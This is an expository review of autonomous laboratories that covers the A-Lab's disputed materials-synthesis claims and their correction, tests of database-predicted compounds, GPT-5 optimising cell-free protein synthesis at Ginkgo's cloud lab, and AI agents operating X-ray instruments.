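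All four samples of CaFe₂P₂O₉ came out glassy, with little of the target in them. A different algorithm then reran the same four recipes at 800 °C to find out which compounds form before the target, and each time it found calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. According to the Materials Project, turning those two into the target releases only 8 meV per atom, which is too little to drive a reaction between solids in a few hours.

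The algorithm assumes that solid powders react two at a time, so it looked for combinations of precursors that contained no pair known to produce iron phosphate. It found two. One behaved like the first four. The other, which combined calcium oxide with the iron oxide Fe₃O₄ and diammonium phosphate, gave a different intermediate at 900 °C. Szymanski and colleagues calculate that this intermediate releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts with calcium oxide to form the target. At 1,000 °C the sample was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉, and the software stopped, having used 13 samples.

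This closed loop does roughly what a good chemist would do, and we can see from the record why it made each choice. The software also keeps a list of the reactions it has observed, 88 by the end of the campaign, and skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from them. But the learning stage contributed less than the example of one compound suggests. By the team's current count, 30 of the 36 targets the A-Lab made came from the recipes based on the literature, and only six needed the second algorithm.

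### Ordered and disordered crystals

The original paper reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%, and used the phrase "novel materials" in its title. In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues published a critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined the 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab's researchers had made by regrinding or reheating samples themselves. Their main objection concerns compositional disorder, in which two elements are randomly distributed over the same positions in a crystal.

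Common salt is a grid in which sodium and chlorine alternate. Potassium chloride has the same grid with potassium in place of sodium. If a crystal contains both metals, they usually occupy the metal positions at random, and chemists can make such crystals with any proportion of the two. Nobody would call each proportion a new material. If the sodium and potassium instead alternated in a strict sequence, the crystal would have a longer repeating unit and a different symmetry, and could fairly be called a new compound.

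Diffraction can tell the two apart if the metals are different enough. The random crystal gives the same peaks as ordinary salt, slightly shifted. The ordered one gives these peaks too, along with some extra ones from the longer repeating unit. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the extra peaks depend on how much the two elements differ in their number of electrons. For a simple row of alternating atoms with Z₁ and Z₂ electrons, the strength of an extra peak compared with a main one is roughly

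((Z₁ − Z₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂))².

Sodium has 11 electrons and potassium has 19, which gives about 7%, enough to see in a good scan. Iron (26) and cobalt (27) give 0.04%, and tin (50) and antimony (51) give 0.01%. When the electron counts are this close, the extra peaks can't be distinguished from noise, and the ordered and random crystals have practically the same pattern.

A program that checks only whether the scan matches the predicted compound will then report a match in both cases. One of the A-Lab's targets, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, had an ordered arrangement of tin and antimony. Chemists had reported the disordered version in the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's pattern with that compound and some tin oxide. They argue that when known compounds account for the data, there is no reason to infer an unknown one. Four other targets belonged to the same family of compounds, which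 are related to the pigment Naples yellow.

In other cases the scan could have settled the question. Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people had made by hand, has the same grid as salt, with oxygen in place of chlorine. The prediction put nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium on the faces, which should produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern has no peak there. The size of the cube also points to a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for decades. The cube is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel should be about 4.203 wide, the same width as in the A-Lab team's own structure file.

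For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the telltale peak should appear at 9.3°. The A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### The rest of the critique

Leeman and colleagues looked most closely at the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes (the later correction also has 36, by coincidence). In 24, they found no evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly, often missing strong peaks, that it could not support any conclusion. In eight, the A-Lab researchers had replaced the predicted structure with a different one, usually disordered, when they fitted the data. Three compounds were already in the ICSD. Many samples had more than one of these problems.

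Only one of the 43 compounds, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had convincing data. Mineralogists described it in 2023 as the natural mineral crocobelonite, after the A-Lab team had submitted its manuscript but before the paper appeared. Leeman and colleagues accept that the target was probably present in two other cases, but both of those compounds were also in the literature. Their most generous estimate of the success rate is 3 of 58 targets, or 5%.

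They also think the threshold was too low. A sample that is half other material would not usually be accepted as a new compound. Solid-state chemists who claim a new compound normally try to make it nearly pure, because otherwise they cannot measure its composition reliably, and several chemical societies require this measurement for newly reported materials.

The refinement software also looks like a weak point. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight scans of the same lithium manganese oxide and tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds. The A-Lab then used it on targets with up to six elements, in samples that often contained several phases. A person took over when the automatic fit was poor, so the software did not cause all the mistakes. Leeman and colleagues argue that a good numerical fit can never be enough to confirm a structure, because a tiny missing peak hardly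 affects the score but can rule the structure out. An expert knows which small peaks matter for the question at hand.

The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw measurements or the instrument's settings, so they reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs. They offer possible explanations for many samples but did not refit all 43. They show that known compounds could account for most of the patterns, but they do not prove that the targets were absent. This still undermines the original claim, because whoever announces a discovery has to prove it. The A-Lab had made its samples and chosen its next experiments without much trouble, but it had not reached what Xu and colleagues call evidential closure.

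### What the correction changed

*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, nearly 26 months after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. That left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They reanalysed the X-ray diffraction scans by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive, because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases. The corrected result is 36 of 57, or 63%, and reviewers have examined the new analysis.

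The A-Lab researchers also narrowed their claim that the materials were new, writing that they were new to the prediction platform but "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones. For most of the targets, the supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds.

The team maintains that the platform reached the right conclusion in those 36 cases, and that no satisfactory fit to the scans is possible without the target. But the team counts partially disordered versions of the predicted compound as the target, as long as the crystal structure and overall composition are the same. Szymanski and colleagues argue that this is justified because databases like the Materials Project can only represent ordered crystals, even when the real material is likely to be disordered. The corrected paper therefore still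 lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a compound that the researchers made by hand, and the supplement cites a 1992 study of magnesium–nickel oxides.

Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this approach in 2024. They consider it wrong to treat the ordered and disordered versions as the same compound, because disorder changes how a material conducts, responds to a magnetic field and performs as a catalyst. The correction does not address that argument, and the new count still rests almost entirely on X-ray diffraction, without the composition measurements they asked for. On several compounds, the two sides now seem to agree about what the A-Lab made and disagree only about whether to count it. The result of 36 out of 57 is useful to someone who wants a working recipe for a given composition, but it means very little as a count of discoveries.

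### Why the predictions come out disordered

The databases have a built-in bias towards order. A standard calculation needs a whole atom at every position, and it gives the energy at absolute zero. A furnace is hot, and heat favours disorder. If a fraction x of the shared positions holds one element and the rest hold another, random mixing lowers the free energy, for each shared position, by

kT × [−x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

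where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For Mg₃NiO₄ at 1,000 °C, x is a quarter and the formula gives about 62 meV. Half the atoms are oxygen and do not mix, so this comes to 31 meV per atom. The ordered crystal would have to be at least that much lower in energy than the random one to win at that temperature. The A-Lab selected its targets with a cutoff of 10 meV.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by a group at the University of Florida, tested how much this matters. The group picked 34 three-element compounds, nearly all metallic, that the Materials Project or one of two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria, lists as stable or nearly so. People did the laboratory work. They used arc melting, in which pieces of the elements are melted together with an electric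 arc in a chamber of argon, for 15 to 30 seconds at a time, several times over. They also heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into order.

The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Applying the lesson of the A-Lab, they had their search program compare each scan with a disordered version of every ordered structure. Claude wrote some of the code and ran refinements on their instructions, but the researchers made the final decisions.

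| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, according to at least one database | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another random mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

Of the eight compounds in the first two rows, three were already in the literature. The team found this only in a later, more thorough search, because the databases had not marked them as known. Three others were new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A 1974 study had named YCoSi₃, but the Florida group was the first to report its structure. The last, YAl₃Cu₂, is an ordered relative of a known compound with different proportions. For three of the samples in the disordered row, X-ray data could not show whether the structure was ordered or disordered.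 Two of these contain iron and cobalt, and the extra peaks from ordering would be at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest peak.

The Florida group made three clear discoveries in 34 attempts, or about 9%, against the A-Lab's 63%. Much of that difference comes from what each group counted as a success. If the Florida group had included disordered versions and known compounds, as the A-Lab team does, it would have had about 16 successes in 34 attempts, or 47%. The comparison is rough, since the A-Lab baked oxides and phosphates while the Florida group melted metals, but it suggests that the robots were not unusually good or bad at making materials.

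Earlier tests had given very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected, and one by Narayan and colleagues in which none of 15 did. Gautier's group tested only one family of compounds, those with three elements in equal proportions and 18 valence electrons, where chemists already had good intuitions about what is stable. The purest products were also at least 130 meV per atom lower in energy than any competing mixture, about five times the typical margin for the compounds that formed in Florida. Narayan's group tried sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known compound. In a more recent study, researchers made 7 of 16 targets from a database, but they said that chemists had already reported six of the seven.

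A single hit rate for "AI-predicted materials" means little without the chemical family, the margin of stability and the rule for counting hits. Of the 31 Florida targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Some quick checks might help. A published model estimates from the formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with a probability above 50% formed in an ordered structure. Di Gianluca and colleagues then kept only targets that had a probability below 20%, lay below the OQMD hull and had a structure that calculations showed would not distort spontaneously. Eight of the 11 remaining targets formed, and none of the other 23 did. The separation is impressive, but the researchers chose the criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria need testing on new compounds.

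### A compound and a recipe in four minutes

*From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, reports that AI has predicted millions of stable structures, but researchers have made only several hundred of them. Language-model agents are now making it much faster to turn a list of predicted structures into a specific laboratory plan.

Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, access to everything their group in Bochum had built over a decade. This included Alexandria, with about 15 million calculations of crystals, and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked it, in plain words, for a cheap, non-toxic semiconductor that nobody had tried in a solar cell and that a laboratory could make.

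The agent answered in 4 minutes and 20 seconds, after 45 tool calls. It first considered SrSnS₂, a compound of strontium, tin and sulfur. The reaction table showed that forming it from strontium sulfide and tin sulfide would release only 6 meV per atom. The agent rejected the compound because it concluded that the two metals would probably mix at random at furnace temperatures, a problem the A-Lab had missed. It chose Sr₂ZnP₂ instead, which chemists had made once, in 2011. The plan gave the proportions of the elements, a crucible material that would not react with them, a slow hold near 400 °C to use up the phosphorus and a final temperature of 900 to 1,000 °C. The agent warned that the product would release phosphine, a poisonous gas, on contact with water. It also explained how to interpret the scan if the synthesis failed. One by-product would mean too little strontium, and another would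 mean that some of the zinc had boiled away.

In a second example the agent found a possible new compound of barium, zirconium and sulfur, Ba₄ZrS₆. If the calculation is right, a known compound in the same family should not be stable. The energy difference was only 18 meV per atom, while calculations for sulfides are typically off by 83 meV per atom, so the agent proposed the reaction between the two compounds as an experimental test. In the third example the researchers asked for a material that could survive in air. The agent designed one and recommended a more accurate calculation of its band gap, which determines the light it absorbs, before anyone tried to make it. The researchers ran that calculation and found that the gap was too small, but the agent's backup candidate did better.

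These plans are plausible, and the agent was sensible about its own uncertainty. But Pires and colleagues made none of the compounds in the three examples, though they checked some of the proposals with further calculations. Each answer also came from a single run. The reaction table is unreliable on its own, because ranking recipes by the energy they release does worse than chance at picking the precursors that chemists have used. And when chemists made Sr₂ZnP₂ in 2011, half of its zinc positions were empty, so the real material may not have the band gap calculated for the perfect crystal.

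Because such proposals are so easy to produce, the queue for the furnace and the X-ray instrument will get longer. Pires and colleagues suggest connecting such agents to autonomous laboratories, which would test the plans. Those laboratories would need a better way of judging their products than the A-Lab had in 2023.

### The A-Lab in 2026

The A-Lab has moved in this direction. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes it working through the night with nobody in the room. A custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments. Gerbrand Ceder, the materials scientist who runs the lab, and his colleagues set the direction of research, decide what to test, and maintain and improve the machines.

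When the A-Lab stops overnight, the cause is usually mundane, such as a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder bottle. The robots cannot always recover, so the system emails and messages a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Szymanski and colleagues counted such faults over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. The average fault rate was about 3.9%, and it fell as the team learned what tended to go wrong. Nearly nine in ten faults were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up, and the laboratory lost about 0.5% of its samples to broken crucibles. A fault pauses one station while the others keep running, so a single jam seldom ruins a night's work.

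According to Sisson, the A-Lab gets through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But people still have to verify what it finds, and Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people still have to analyse the results.

The earlier dispute may matter less now that the A-Lab, in its battery work, also measures how well its products conduct ions, in addition to taking X-ray scans. A conductivity measurement cannot show whether a compound is new or how its atoms are arranged, but it does test whether the powder might be useful in a battery.

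## A language model optimising protein synthesis in a remote laboratory

The A-Lab's hardest problem was identifying what it had made. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, largely avoided this problem by choosing to produce a protein that glows green. In an experiment published in February 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 wrote recipes for the protein, and robots in Ginkgo's laboratory tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the ingredients for one gram cost $422 with the best recipe, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and that the yield was 27% higher.

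Ginkgo's facility is a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that users instruct remotely through software. GPT-5 could therefore run experiments without its own equipment, but only ones that Ginkgo's machines could do.

### Making protein without living cells

Companies usually make a protein such as insulin by putting its gene into living cells and growing the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers break the cells open and use the liquid inside, the lysate, which still contains the machinery that reads genes and assembles proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, amino acids to build it from, and nucleotides for the RNA copies of the gene. They also add an energy source, salts and a buffer to keep the acidity steady. Because there are no cells to grow, a researcher can test a new protein in about a day.

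The effect of each ingredient depends on the others. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) describe the previous record-holding recipe in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*. They started from a stripped-down mixture that made about 0.5 grams of protein per litre. Adding buffer, magnesium, glucose, ribose or phosphate on its own did not raise the yield, but their final recipe contains all five and makes 2.4 grams per litre. With 21 optional ingredients, there are about two million possible combinations, not counting different amounts of each.

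GPT-5's goal was to minimise this ratio:

cost per gram = cost of one litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein that the litre makes

The cost per gram of protein depends on the yield as well as the price of the ingredients, so adding an ingredient that raises the yield can reduce the cost, and a cheaper substitute that lowers the yield can increase it.

### From a recipe to a measurement

GPT-5 designed its experiments one plate at a time. Each plate has 384 wells, enough for 78 recipes with four copies of each, plus controls and known amounts of the purified protein. The protocol fixed the lysate, the DNA and a basic mixture of buffer, salts and amino acids, which together took up 9 of the 20 microlitres in each well. GPT-5 chose the ingredients for the other 11 microlitres from a price list.

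The language model wrote each design as a structured file. A validation program then checked the layout, the controls, the number of copies, the volumes and whether the laboratory had the ingredients. The researchers requested twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check. They also tried ranking the designs that passed. In the first three rounds, a second language model scored them in the role of a senior scientist, and in the last round the scores came from a rubric written by human experts. The researchers could not establish that the designs the second model scored higher were better.

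Ginkgo's software converted the approved files into commands for the instruments. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robot arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. The machines dispensed the ingredients, added the DNA and lysate, and moved the plates to an incubator, where they usually stayed for 20 hours. Another instrument then shone blue light on each well and measured the green light that came back. Comparing this measurement with the wells of purified protein gave the yield in grams per litre.

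GPT-5 received the yields, looked for trends, wrote a notebook entry with its observations and new hypotheses, and then produced the next set of designs. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, this took about an hour per cycle, so this step was a small part of the total time.

Of the 480 plates in the six rounds, two had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, seems to have been describing the same plate when she told Scientific American that the model had set the amount of water to a negative number and Ginkgo's staff ran the experiment anyway. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. An error rate below 1% is impressive,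 but the rate covers only designs that had already passed the validation program.

### Six rounds in six months

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from its training alone |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | It could use some of the extra ingredients it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained literature, analysis tools and fuller data; people improved the lysate and DNA |
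| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The rubric helped select the designs |

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from 0 to 5 and report a total of 29,527 recipes, about 1,500 more than the sum of the individual rounds. The better-known totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes cover the whole project.

At first the measurements were too noisy to be much use. In many cases the four copies of a recipe varied by more than 40%. This was a failure of operational closure, in the sense used earlier, because the wells did not reliably contain what the design called for. Criticism of the variation in GPT-5's notebook helped to reveal the problem. Ginkgo's staff then identified by hand the solutions that the dispensing machine handled badly. They diluted some and reformulated others that had formed solids, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

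The biggest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer and data-analysis software. The researchers gave it an early version of the paper by Olsen and colleagues, including the recipe it was meant to beat. It also began to receive raw measurements, records of dispensing errors and actual incubation times. But Ginkgo had just switched to a new DNA template and improved its method of preparing lysate. These changes coincided, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model's better tools.

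People chose the problem, the protein and the measure of success, wrote the instrument protocols, and bought the new ingredients. The paper credits eight people with preparing and loading materials and doing the manual experiments, eight with making lysate and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the system as a closed loop, but people made changes between rounds, so it doesn't meet the definition used here. The system fits L2 best, because GPT-5 did most of the experimental design and data analysis while people controlled the direction of the project and validated the result.

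### Where the savings came from

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the costs for the record recipe and GPT-5's cheapest one.

| | Olsen's recipe | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,533 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $143 | $79 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Protein made, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

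Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices as Olsen's group wherever these were available, so none of the saving came from finding cheaper suppliers. If the changes are counted one at a time, using less lysate and DNA lowers the cost from $698 to $561 per gram, savings on other ingredients lower it to $535, and the higher yield lowers it to $422. About half of the total saving then comes from the lysate and DNA, a tenth from the other ingredients and two-fifths from the yield. These shares depend on the order, and the yield accounts for just over half if it is counted first.

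Ginkgo's protocol, not GPT-5, set the amounts of lysate and DNA. Lysate made up 25% of the mixture, against 30% in Olsen's recipe, and the protocol used little more than half as much DNA. Using less of both saves money only if the mixture still works well, and it did. Each litre of lysate made about 53% more protein than in Olsen's recipe. GPT-5's choice of ingredients probably helped, but the improved lysate and DNA template may have helped too. Only the tenth of the saving that came from the other ingredients is clearly due to GPT-5's recipe.

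That part came mostly from the nucleotides. The recipe uses about a fifth as much of three nucleotides as Olsen's does. It replaces the fourth with guanine, a cheaper building block, and adds more ribose so that the lysate can make the fourth nucleotide. Olsen's group had already found that this substitution works.

GPT-5 also drew some general conclusions from the data. For example, in round 6 the typical recipe with spermidine, a cheap additive, made almost twice as much protein as the typical recipe without it. But the recipes also differed in other ways, and the cheapest one contains no spermidine. Smith and colleagues say the model's explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

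These are ingredient costs, which are very different from retail prices. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells a version of the mixture, and its *CFPS Economy kit* page lists the smallest size, one millilitre, at $90. The advertised yield is just over one gram per litre, so a customer buying that size pays roughly $90,000 per gram of protein. Ginkgo says the kit makes over 40% more protein per dollar than its standard one.

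### How fair was the comparison?

Olsen's group tried to minimise the cost of the ingredients other than lysate and DNA, and did so well that those two now make up more than 90% of the total cost. GPT-5's recipe was therefore compared on total cost with a recipe that nobody had optimised for it.

Ginkgo also did not rerun Olsen's recipe. The $698 is calculated from the published cost and yield, with lysate made in another laboratory. If Ginkgo's lysate is better, Olsen's recipe might also have made more protein in Boston. Olsen and colleagues sent their recipe to two other universities, where researchers prepared their own lysate, and the yields agreed to within about 9%. This suggests that the recipe gives similar yields in different laboratories, but it doesn't show how much protein it would make with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA. Ginkgo could have found out by testing the recipe in a few dozen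 extra wells.

The winning figures also come from small tubes that people filled by hand. The robots' plates let in less oxygen, which the reaction needs. In the plates, the cheapest recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, at about $4,400 per gram. Smith's group estimated from a graph that Olsen's recipe made about 0.25 grams per litre in similar plates. Another of GPT-5's recipes made much more in the plates, 0.72 grams per litre, and cost $430 per gram in tubes. This may be the more useful result for other automated laboratories, although the yield varied widely across the eight copies, with a standard deviation of 0.38 grams per litre.

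Oxygen supply can matter as much as the recipe. Olsen's group made 3.7 grams of protein per litre with its own recipe in a small reactor supplied with pure oxygen. At the same ingredient cost per litre, that would be about $453 per gram, close to GPT-5's best. GPT-5 could not test changes to the reactor or oxygen supply because it controlled only the ingredients.

The tube tests do provide fresh evidence that the chosen recipes' results in the plates were not just luck. All six recipes in the final list beat the record, at $422 to $470 per gram. However, no outside laboratory took part in these tests, and all the researchers work or used to work for the two companies, which paid for the study.

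### Proteins that do not glow

The green protein is a popular choice because it is stable, folds easily and can be measured in seconds. Jiao told Scientific American that designing the best biology experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a good answer is difficult both to find and to verify. A glowing protein makes verification much easier. But the best recipe for one protein may not suit another, and most medically useful proteins need slower tests to show how much has formed and whether it works.

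Smith and colleagues tried one of their six recipes on twelve other proteins. Six were abundant enough to see with a standard laboratory method, and a more sensitive test detected nine. They did not make the same twelve with Olsen's recipe, so it is unclear whether the poor results came from GPT-5's recipe or from proteins that are difficult to make. Olsen's group made more than 20 proteins with its recipe, including 15 of medical interest, and checked that four of them worked. The group had to modify the mixture for the medical proteins, and its recipe did not give the highest yield for every protein.

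OpenAI acknowledges that its result covers one protein and one cell-free system. Its later work has moved to designing the proteins themselves. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's newer models bind to five targets. Binding is closer than glowing to what a medicine has to do, but these results provide little evidence on whether a language model is good at optimising a mixture.

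### Would a conventional optimiser have done as well?

Smith and colleagues did not run another optimiser for comparison. They argue that experiments on this scale and at this speed would have been impossible without a laboratory driven by a language model, but most of the speed came from the robots. A program using Bayesian optimisation could also have chosen 78 recipes for each plate, and in minutes. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the result to running experiments around the clock rather than to superior intelligence.

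GPT-5 also tested far more recipes, about 15,000 in the last three rounds alone, compared with 1,231 in the Olsen group's whole campaign. That campaign took about 175 hours of laboratory work and $8.35 worth of small-molecule ingredients. The group combined standard statistical designs, a machine-learning program called METIS and the researchers' own judgement, and found that no single computational method was best. With twelve times as many experiments, the same mix of methods might well have beaten the group's record.

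Olsen's group offers some evidence in favour of a language model. It tested two recipes that other teams had found with machine learning, and each made less than a third as much protein as the group's own recipe. Some of the older recipes it tested were designed for other strains of bacteria, so the comparison may not be entirely fair. The group thinks it succeeded because it kept adding and removing ingredients instead of adjusting a fixed list. A conventional optimiser cannot suggest an ingredient outside its design space, just as the chemist's algorithm could not find a seventh solvent.

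GPT-5 proposed more than 20 ingredients. Several ended up in the best recipes, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. Before it had seen Olsen's paper, it also suggested replacing expensive nucleotides, called triphosphates, with cheaper monophosphates, a change that was central to Olsen's recipe. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo and one of the study's lead researchers, emphasised this suggestion when journalists asked what the model had contributed (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). However, at least three of the nine older recipes in Olsen's comparison already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 may have been recalling the literature, which is useful but not a discovery.

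Michael Jewett, the bioengineer whose laboratory produced Olsen's recipe, called the experiment "a pretty big deal" in *Scientific American*. But according to Buntz, he told *Nature* that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is hard to know how much his group's paper helped GPT-5.

A fair test would give the language model and a conventional optimiser the same starting recipe, lysate, ingredients and number of plates. A second test could let the language model request new ingredients. The optimiser would probably do about as well at adjusting quantities, since thousands of measurements per round are plenty for a statistical model. The language model is more likely to have an advantage in choosing ingredients and noticing problems in the data. It could also set the design space for the optimiser to search.

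The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports that Kelly has spent months planning a contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models. The contest would leave out a cheaper alternative, an ordinary optimisation program connected to the same robots.

### What a cloud laboratory changes

A language model can use a cloud laboratory much as it uses any other online service, by sending a file and reading what comes back. A university group could do the same without buying robots. In March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks opened its laboratory to outside customers, with prices starting at $39 per run. The company says the laboratory gives access to more than 70 instruments.

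The simplest way for customers to instruct the laboratory is to pick a standard protocol and fill in the inputs. For example, skills.sh's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a set of instructions for AI agents using the service, lists a protocol that tests whether the cell-free system can make the protein encoded by a customer's gene sequence. For anything else, customers describe the experiment in ordinary language to EstiMate, an AI agent that assesses whether the machines can do it and what it would cost.

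The platform limits which experiments a model can run. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols for the GPT-5 experiment. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the model would work on biology rather than debug robot code. As a result, GPT-5 could not change how the robots incubated the plates or choose a better-aerated vessel. An experiment that needs an unsupported instrument has to wait until people add one, or be run in another laboratory.

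### Screening experiments and customers

Remote access also raises a security problem. In Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warns that AI could let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable aims. The difficulty of doing biology has given some protection against misuse. A model that can design experiments and a laboratory that carries them out each remove part of that difficulty.

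Every remote experiment has to pass through an operator who can refuse it. The operator can verify who the customer is and what the work is for, check the requested genes and materials against lists of dangerous ones, and send unusual requests to a biosafety specialist. These safety checks need to be separate from the technical checks. GPT-5's validation program tested whether a plate could run, and EstiMate assesses compatibility and price, but a harmful experiment could be technically feasible and affordable.

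The risk in the GPT-5 experiment was low because people had chosen a harmless protein, written the protocols and approved every ingredient. In the Chalmers yeast study, researchers reviewed each plan for safety, but this becomes impractical when a model submits hundreds of plates, many with only slightly different recipes. It would be more practical for people to approve a campaign's limits in advance and review any request that goes beyond them, such as one for a new organism, gene or type of material. Even then, a laboratory operator sees only its own orders, so it could miss a project that someone has divided between several laboratories.

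OpenAI says the experiment may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the paper on the experiment names no specific safeguards.

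## AI agents running X-ray, thin-film and chemical-analysis instruments

In three experiments published in 2026, language-model agents operated laboratory instruments themselves, which GPT-5 did not do when it chose recipes for Ginkgo's robots. These agents are language models that work in a loop, calling tools or instruments and reading the results. One aligned a crystal in an X-ray beam, another grew thin films and examined them, and a third decided which samples to run through a chemical analyser.

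Scientific instruments suit control by AI agents because software already runs them. Motors turn the sample, a computer sets the voltages and the measurement arrives as a file, so the agent needs no physical help once somebody has loaded the sample. At an X-ray source in California, for example, Berkeley Lab used an agent that looked up the past range of one magnet setting, wrote a control script and measured the height of the electron beam five times at each of 30 values of the setting. The instruments also return results quickly. A run on the chemical analyser takes about 15 minutes, whereas the yeast in the Chalmers study had to grow for 20 hours.

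### Aligning a crystal in an X-ray beam

Arun Bansil, a physicist at Northeastern University in Boston, and his colleagues described their "AI X-ray scientist" in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested it at the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource, a ring about 230 metres around in which circulating electrons give off X-rays. The X-rays travel down straight tunnels called beamlines, where scientists place their samples.

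The agent's task was to find out which way a crystal was pointing. The angle θ at which layers of atoms a distance d apart strongly reflect X-rays of wavelength λ satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ.

θ is 14.5° for a wavelength of 1 ångström and layers 2 ångströms apart. The A-Lab's powders always contained some grains at the correct angle. With a single crystal, someone has to turn it until the layers meet the beam at that angle, and an error of one degree usually loses the reflection. Once the scientist has found reflections from two different sets of layers, software can work out the crystal's orientation and calculate the motor positions for all the other reflections.

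Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* describes how an AI agent worked out a crystal's orientation with only broad guidance. The agent sent commands to the diffractometer, the machine that holds and turns the crystal, and analysed the resulting pattern. It then chose a tool for the next step and adjusted the motors until it had found the orientation. When a motor in the device that orients the sample caused an unexpected problem, the agent noticed, changed its approach and used what it had learned in later steps. A fixed script, written on the assumption that every motor reaches its commanded position, might have kept searching in the wrong place.

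Alignment is a good first task for an agent because it has a right answer that the instrument can check. If the calculated orientation is correct, the next reflection appears where the software predicts. For the same reason, success at alignment is weak evidence of scientific judgement. Bansil prefers to call the system a "scientist" rather than an "agent" because it reasons about what it observes instead of following prescribed instructions, but people decided what to measure and why. The university describes the test as a simulated experiment, so it seems to have been a rehearsal on real equipment rather than a study of a new material.

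The announcement gives no success rate and no comparison with beamline staff or a conventional alignment program. *AutoXRD* (2026), which presents a rival agent for powder analysis, criticises earlier diffraction agents in general because their developers tested only their own designs, on small sets of cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can recover from a fault than that it saves time.

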